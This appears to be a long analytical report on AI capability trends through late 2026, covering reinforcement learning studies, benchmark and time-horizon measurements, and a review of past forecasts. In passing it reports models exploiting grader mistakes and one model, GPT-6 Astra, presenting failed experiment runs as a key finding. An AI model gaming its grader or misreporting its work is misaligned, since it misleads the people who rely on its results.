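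"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025) compared open models of 7 billion to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on tests of maths, code and reasoning about images. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of maths and science problems called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

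A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 problems on a 100-problem test, and no chance on the other 20. It solves about 4 with one attempt at each problem, and nearly all 80 with 128 attempts at each. Training then raises its chance to 60% on 70 of those 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 10. The trained model solves about 42 with one attempt and 70 with 128, so it is far more useful but can solve fewer of the problems.

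Yue and colleagues found this narrowing within a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Base models could solve almost every problem that their trained versions could. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest maths problems and usually found at least one valid solution per problem. In coding, a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

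Training a small model on a stronger model's written solutions, known as distillation, did widen the range of problems it could solve. A 7-billion-weight model trained on R1's reasoning solved considerably more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. A developer can therefore give a model new ways of reasoning if another model already has them, but distillation doesn't explain how the strongest model gets them.

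#### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change their result. One of the coding models they tested had trained for 832 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Nvidia researchers tested longer training in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for more than 2,000 updates on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. The gains depended on how long training lasted and were smaller on tasks where the original model was already strong.

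*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that after reinforcement learning, three models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed ahead of their base models, while a smaller model's lead narrowed. This is weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, because the tests allowed at most 16 attempts and they often saw base models catch up only after more than that.

The dispute matters less for long tasks, where a large enough gain in reliability amounts to a new ability. Suppose a base model gets each step of a problem right 80% of the time, training raises this to 99%, and one mistake ruins the attempt. On a 20-step problem, the base model succeeds about 1% of the time, so 128 attempts will probably include a success. On a 200-step problem, the base model's chance of success is less than one in a billion billion, while the trained model succeeds about 13% of the time. Yue and colleagues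 acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain the right solution. So whether the base model already had an ability depends on how many attempts are counted.

Their results still give reason to doubt how much this kind of training can discover. When a model never succeeds at a task, developers have to find a way to get it started, such as adding easier versions of the task or distilling from a stronger model.

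### How much faster progress became

Epoch AI first measured the change using the 17 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 that had set a new record on its index. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% speed-up from October 2024.

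The 90% interval for the estimated date ends in August 2024, shortly before OpenAI released the preview of o1 in September. This is a problem for the view that reasoning models caused the steeper trend, but the fitting method may explain it. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in September would tend to make the steeper line start before then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, allowing for a jump, and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

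The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the measure covers only about a year of models from before the change, so a break would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate rely mostly on maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

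In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. When the preview of o1 came out, the two lines were already 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the old line would have reached about 144, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. A forecaster who had correctly measured the trend before reasoning models and extended it would have been almost 19 points too low in less than two years. (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method in November 2026, so newer scores may not be directly comparable.)

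Epoch AI doesn't say how much of this came from the new training. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning, and more compute per answer at about the same time. DeepSeek's models allow the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because R1 and the earlier V3 share a base model. R1 scored 139.7 to V3's 133.1, a gain of about a year's progress at the old rate. Even that gain combines the effects of better training and longer answers.

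Models without reasoning may also have started improving faster. Their best score rose by 6.5 points in the 18 months to September 2024, then by another 4.9 in five months. The comparison rests on few models, and each score is uncertain by several points, but the figures suggest that better data or other improvements may explain part of the acceleration.

The jump and the steeper slope also need different explanations. Introducing a new method can cause a jump, but progress stays fast only if developers keep improving the method or using more of it. Reinforcement learning took little compute at first, so companies could increase that amount very quickly. By November 2025, Sutskever had heard that they were using more compute for it than for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of the training budget, the compute used for it can't grow much faster than the budget.

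### What each side can claim

People who think existing methods are enough can point out that DeepSeek started from an ordinary pretrained model, used a very simple reward and needed no new theory of intelligence. The expected shortage of text didn't stop progress either. But the result couldn't have been predicted from spending, because until someone had run the training at scale, there was no curve relating reinforcement learning compute to performance that forecasters could extend.

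Critics can say that the old recipe did need a new method. Those who were wrong assumed that this method would be hard to find or slow to spread. The case doesn't settle whether AI needs the particular ideas critics consider missing. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts are hardly efficient learning, and its weights don't change when people use it.

People who extrapolate trends can easily miss this change. In Epoch AI's first analysis, two lines fitted the data only moderately better than one, with odds of about six to one in their favour. A single line through those four years would have hidden the change of method and been a poor guide to the faster progress that followed.

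The case is weaker evidence that AI will do the remaining research, because human researchers developed this method. AI did help with parts of the work. DeepSeek-V3, for example, compared pairs of answers to help train the model that judged helpfulness. But the difficult part was choosing a simple idea from many plausible ones and giving it enough compute. An AI system with the judgment to do that in 2022 might have led to reasoning models sooner, if the base models of the time were good enough for the method to work.

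## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work?

DeepSeek could train R1 on millions of attempts because a program could check which ones were right. No such program exists for much of what people do at work, such as writing a clear report. So existing methods are enough only if practice on maths and code also makes a model better at work that can't be checked quickly, or if developers can build good checks for everything else.

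A model that learns in maths to notice its own mistakes and abandon a failing approach could do the same in a historical essay. But Sutskever's example of a student who practised only for contests suggests that these habits may not carry over. People can also build checks for open-ended work by describing what good work looks like and having a second model grade against that description. This depends on how well the second model can judge such work, and DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning because models learn to exploit the graders' mistakes.

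### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics suits current training extremely well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. A system can therefore get feedback on whether it has succeeded without a person grading its work.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of continuous work if all of them ran the whole time. The human contribution is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a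 heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

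These results are better evidence of carry-over than they may seem. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't determine which intermediate result to attempt first or whether a partial approach is worth continuing. Systems that learned largely from finished answers must have acquired some judgement about these choices.

The systems may also have made up for poor judgement with a huge number of attempts. Ten thousand agents can pursue thousands of bad ideas if a computer rejects the failures at almost no cost. A company looking for a new way to train models can't do this as easily, because its experiments are expensive. People had also posed both problems long before, so the systems didn't have to decide what was worth proving.

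### What METR found in November

Kinniment and colleagues tested models on both checkable and open-ended work. According to Faisal, the time horizon on tasks with clear success criteria doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow from about a working week today to a working year, or about 2,000 hours, in about 20 months.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was evidently lower than what METR would need to use a design. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

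Designing evaluations and judging arguments both test whether AI could supply the checks that current training lacks. A model that designed sound evaluations could produce tests for skills that nobody can measure yet, and one that judged arguments as well as people do could grade work that no ordinary program can. Developers still need people for both tasks.

It is hard to tell how quickly this is changing. Faisal notes that there are only a few judgement tasks. METR's staff also design evaluations professionally, so they are probably demanding judges. Moving from clearly below a bar to slightly above it in a year is real progress, but forecasters can't extrapolate a growth rate from it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

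METR's older results also suggest that the scoring method matters. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since a program can pass every test and still not be something its owner would use.

### Tasks from inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how well agents do the work that its researchers give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If OpenAI measures length as METR does, that suggests a 50% time horizon of two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

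Agents did not always do better on work that is easier to check. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which can take some judgement, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), even though a computer can test much of that code. They may have failed because such code has to fit into a large system that the company's engineers already know.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks and people, and that the goal may change along the way. METR's tasks don't have these features, so part of the gap may come from missing context. A model that learned on the job might pick up that context, which better checks wouldn't provide.

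In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between METR's time horizons and those for real work is much larger at higher reliability. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam uses the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate that METR's method would give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

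Critics have objected that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible, and even a modest share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve with the same slope as GPT-5's, this would make the 80% horizon about five and a half times shorter. If 19% were impossible, it would be about 40 times shorter, which is as large as the whole gap Naam found. The 50% horizon would shrink by less than half in either case, so it is a safer basis for comparison.

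Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon for real work grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Impossible tasks are harder to blame for this, because if their share stayed the same, the measured horizon should still have grown as fast as the model's ability. Employees may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the growth.

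The growth rate matters more than the size of the gap. If horizons for real work doubled as quickly as METR's do, a 33-fold gap would be a lag of about five doublings, or 18 months, and forecasters could simply make their dates that much later. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels, which gives some support to this view. If models improve more slowly at real work, the gap will keep widening, and forecasters will need a separate estimate of that rate. OpenAI's figures favour slower improvement, but they cover only four months at one company.

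### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI gave models work its employees do regularly. In the October round, six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI scored the results against rubrics listing what it would expect from an employee. It would let a model take over a task only if the model satisfied the whole rubric.

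In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They say a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong reported on a round that included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none of the six models met the employee standard.

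One of the failures shows how automatic checks can miss a serious error. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the failed runs as a key finding about what the models could do. A program could have confirmed that the experiment had finished and produced data, but recognizing that the finding was worthless took someone who understood the experiment's purpose.

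Models generally did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or inferring a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. People usually worry about a slightly different weakness, choosing the direction.

Hong and colleagues warn that models may have met the easier items first, so the 65% figure doesn't show that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same point about benchmarks in general, arguing that a small rise in a score can represent a large gain in capability, or the reverse. The standard is also a poor measure of how useful the output is, since a flawed draft may save an employee half a day or take longer to fix than to write from scratch.

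Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task makes sense for tracking the work that remains, but it limits the test to work that AI can't yet do, so some failure is built in. The result that no model passed therefore leaves out a task that AI can usually do.

METR's tasks have a selection problem in the other direction. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Scores on such tasks are likely to rise quickly, while far harder work is left out. Employers choosing the tasks would include plenty of work that is nowhere near being automated.

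### Which limits fell

Chollet's ARC puzzles are the clearest example of AI overcoming a supposed limit. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, using about $4,500 of computation per puzzle, as estimated by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for under $12 per puzzle, nearly 400 times cheaper.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles that often require combining several rules. Reasoning models scored only a few per cent at first. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54%, at about $16 per puzzle.

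ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games with no instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. The same model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems.

MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, says OpenAI got its ARC-AGI-3 score by connecting the model to the games through an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. Products such as Codex normally do this too, so the setup is a fair test of what users get. But the older models in OpenAI's comparison didn't have the same help, so the chart exaggerates how much the model itself improved. ARC Prize called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence.

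Some of the improvement does seem to be in the model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out its reasoning, or "chain of thought" (CoT). Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that take several steps in sequence, including puzzles from the first two ARC tests. Latent Space describes the model as "lightly looped", which presumably means data passes through some of its layers more than once. If that design accounts for much of the gain, a change of architecture, along with more training and compute, helped remove the limit.

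Models can now solve unfamiliar puzzles and games, at least when a computer can check whether they have won. Reasoning models, cheaper computation and better memory between steps contributed to this, and a new design may have too. The claim that language models can't plan over many steps looks much weaker now that they can finish a week of well-defined work.

#### What still stands

Sample efficiency is mostly untested, because ARC scores don't account for earlier training. Epoch AI's graphic-design task gives a small reason to doubt it. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart with far too much information, while the human designer made a simple one.

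Continual learning, as Patel and Sutskever mean it, remains unsolved. Deployed systems still depend on workarounds such as notes and searches of past sessions. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter is also a workaround, since it lets the model remember what it worked out earlier in a game without changing its weights. These methods make long tasks easier, but nobody has shown they can replace the months of experience an employee builds up, and the poor results on complex inference code suggest that they don't yet.

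Models also still struggle with visual and physical tasks. In January 2026, METR reported that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software tasks, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Newer models have probably improved on those figures, but the gap supports LeCun's argument about world models more than the results in maths do.

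Whether AI can invent important concepts is still an open question. An AI system's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is likely to contain ideas that mathematicians will want to study. If they started using some of those ideas on problems that nobody had asked the system to solve, Benson-Tilsen's doubts would be much harder to defend.

### When models outgrow the tests

Even on checkable tasks, the best models have become hard to measure. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge that no longer separates the leading models. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small may be noise.

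A time horizon has no maximum, so when a model solves nearly every task, the estimate's margin of error widens. METR learns most from tasks that a model completes about half the time. If a model's chance of success is p, the information a task gives about the position of the curve is proportional to p(1 − p). A task with a 98% chance of success therefore gives about a thirteenth as much information as one with a 50% chance, and adding hundreds of easy tasks barely narrows the margin of error.

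By February 2026, METR's previous task set had too few long tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate had been about 14.5 hours before a correction, and Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that range is about six and a half times the bottom, which amounts to nearly ten months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The same result could therefore support either the view that AI had suddenly sped up or the view that it was on its old trend.

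The same thing happened with GPT-6 Astra when it couldn't write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found the model close to the limit of the paper's tasks and could only place its time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes.

Longer tasks reduce this problem but are expensive to make. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to try it, so most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks are twice as high as they should be, the best models' horizons will be too long, however many tasks METR adds.

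Measured times have problems too. ErnestScribbler found that horizons rise by 28% to 47% when the analysis includes people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If so, those tasks would have taken a typical expert longer than METR recorded, and AI horizons may have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

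## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress that people can now check were too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in contests to forecast world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, but anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, which assumed that existing trends would continue, also underestimated progress.

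Many of these errors come from assumptions about whether progress requires a discovery. Forecasters predict an advance too late if they think it requires a discovery when more training is enough, and too early if they think the necessary method already exists when it doesn't.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. The two groups gave these probabilities to what AI had achieved by mid-2025:

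| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four things would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about one in 500. These figures exaggerate the mistake because the outcomes weren't independent. All four depended on how fast language models would improve, so the forecasters' mistake was closer to one misjudgement than to four separate ones.

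The same people were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

#### A Millennium Prize problem

The institute now surveys experts regularly through a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. AI systems produced proofs for two of the problems within about a year.

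The error was mainly about timing, since an event given a 60% chance should happen more often than not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports a median of only about 20% for 2030.

The question's resolution rules partly excuse this. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. It took seven years to accept the solution to the one problem that people had solved before. A forecast for 2030 was therefore in effect about whether someone would publish a solution by the end of 2028, and the question can't formally resolve in AI's favour before late 2028.

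Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the interview, gave a 40% chance for 2030, about twice the panel's median. He had considered the historical rate, which was discouraging because these problems had been around for about a century on average and mathematicians had solved one. But he gave a lot of weight to Demis Hassabis's statement in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. Hassabis was right about the timing to within a few months, although OpenAI solved one first.

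AI also beat the panel's forecast for FrontierMath. The median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September 2026, even on the hardest version.

#### Time horizons

In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

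The experts' forecast of a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. METR's horizons doubled that often until mid-2024, but Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that they have since doubled about every four months. At the newer rate, the forecast would have been about 6 hours. The experts may have had other reasons for their figure, but it matches an extension of the trend from before reasoning models.

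The median expert also expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a 50% horizon of a working week means an 80% horizon of roughly eight hours already. METR has changed its tasks since the survey, so the comparison is rough.

Another trend forecast failed even faster. Researchers measured how well models reason without writing out their steps. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted a time horizon of more than 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by 2030. By September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that model's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes.

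That estimate depends on an assumption, because Astra answered nearly everything correctly on ten of the 37 benchmarks. Fitting the usual curve to the main set of short-answer tasks gave about two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of much longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that were too easy instead gave 9 minutes. All three figures exceed the forecast for 2028, but only the highest clearly exceeds the one for 2030. If Astra's looped design caused much of the gain, forecasters couldn't have predicted it from the earlier data.

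### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known early failure came from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion. They had already written a program that proved theorems in logic, and they seem to have thought the rest was settled engineering, mostly a matter of extending that program, when it was still open research.

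Ryan Greenblatt made a much smaller error in 2025. He explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and starting larger training runs. He thought this might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

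Greenblatt responded by lowering his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He thought automation before 2028 would now probably need a breakthrough that broke the trend. He also expected horizons to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. They had already reached about one week by November 2026, so his correction was too large.

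#### Grading AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding and then improve itself until it was superintelligent, all during 2027. That was only the single year they considered most likely, although people often treat the title as their prediction. Their median dates were later, which can happen when a forecast has a long tail of later years.

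Eli Lifland, a co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the date was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published in April 2025, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

The AI 2027 scenario includes enough numerical predictions to compare its pace with that of actual events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% speed, reaching that point would take about 32 months, which moves the start of the takeoff to the end of 2027. The group thought that slower growth in compute and staff would delay it further, to mid-2028.

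The accuracy of the predictions varied widely across individual measures. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon was almost exactly on a central path from the forecasters' 2025 model. But the graph they originally published contained an error, and the horizon was growing at only two thirds of the pace shown there.

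The overall grade of 65% also depends on how the group averaged its predictions. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on schedule, so the group averaged each category first to stop compute from dominating. That was a sensible choice, but averaging the 15 directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

By August, the authors judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government had started merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026. That apparently hasn't happened, and the authors recorded it as a clear miss.

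Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI was already speeding up progress by as much as it does in the scenario five months later. In February, AI's effect on research had been one of the measures running behind the scenario's schedule. METR's estimate is very uncertain, so it doesn't establish that reality is now ahead of the scenario, but it does mean that a forecast can look too fast for a year and a half and still turn out roughly right about the event that matters most.

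### Dates that moved later, then earlier

Forecasters changed their dates for advanced AI twice in about 18 months. During 2025 they moved the dates later. Wiblin recalls that by October, people were saying that reasoning models generalised less well than they had hoped and that agents were too unreliable to use. GPT-5 was on the existing trend, but the public considered it a flop. Inside the industry, Patel's interviews about what AI still lacked dominated the discussion.

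Wiblin made a video explaining why forecast dates were getting later, and now calls it perhaps the "worst-timed thing" he has ever published. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5, and in December programmers began to report that agents could finish substantial projects alone. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made progress on continual learning or world models. He thinks more training had made agents' mistakes on each step so rare that programmers could hand over a well-specified task more quickly than they could do it themselves.

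The AI Futures Project's dates followed the same pattern. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, their medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, both thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

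Kokotajlo revised his forecast in the spring for two main reasons. He lowered his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from five and a half months to four, because new models had stayed on the fast trend. He also decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the second change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

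Forecasters should change their forecasts when they see new evidence, and doing so publicly makes their record easier to check. But a median that moves by a year and a half in three months shows how much these dates depend on the latest few models.

LEAP's panel has been steadier. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, first in 2025 and again nine months later, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of the people who answered both times stayed within one level of their first forecast. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which makes sense if they had underestimated AI by more.

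### The 2025 survey

The most accurate forecasts came from a survey by AI Digest of 421 people, whose results Epoch AI analysed. Most were fairly new to AI research or worked outside it. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. At the start of 2025, they forecast the best scores that AI would reach by the end of the year:

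| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of human experts. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, and the other three missed in both directions, so the five together were neither too fast nor too slow. On FrontierMath, the survey's one-year forecast was accurate, while the LEAP panel's forecast for 2030 was out of date within a year. The two groups of forecasters were different, but a one-year forecast also leaves little time for a new method to change the trend.

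The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many also assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before. It grew nearly fivefold, so even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

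They also underestimated how soon OpenAI would judge that its models could help people who have basic training create biological or similar weapons. Many reasoned that models would struggle to invent new threats, which may well have been true. But a model could also meet OpenAI's standard by helping a beginner create a known one.

### Did trend-followers do better?

The survey's biggest benchmark error, on Cybench, supports forecasting by extending trends. Epoch AI read the reasons forecasters gave for their estimates. Two groups considered obstacles and estimated too low. One group said the test was hard but didn't extend its past scores. The other expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because these would suggest that their models were dangerous.

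Predictions about AI forecasting offer a more direct comparison. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville argued that language models might be unsuited to forecasting because they didn't seem able to produce new insights. A year later, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that AI forecasters were now close to the best human forecasters. He had changed his mind partly because models could solve important open problems in mathematics. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), people who extended trend lines had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. That is slightly weaker than beating the best humans, but it is consistent with the timing the trend lines predicted.

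Forecasts that extended a trend have also been wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters noted that scores tend to rise quickly once they start climbing, and expected the test to be nearly solved by the end of 2025. Progress was a little over half of what they expected. Todd's trend forecasts and the one for reasoning without written steps underestimated progress. People who extended trends therefore erred in both directions, while those who based their forecasts on obstacles nearly always underestimated progress in these cases.

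A forecaster also has to choose which trend to extend. Horizons on METR's tasks had doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Starting from METR's revised figure for GPT-5, 214 minutes in August 2025, these rates give the following horizons for November 2026:

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run rate) | 16 hours |
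| 185 days (2024) | 20 hours |
| 170 days (Greenblatt's estimate) | 23 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 37 hours |

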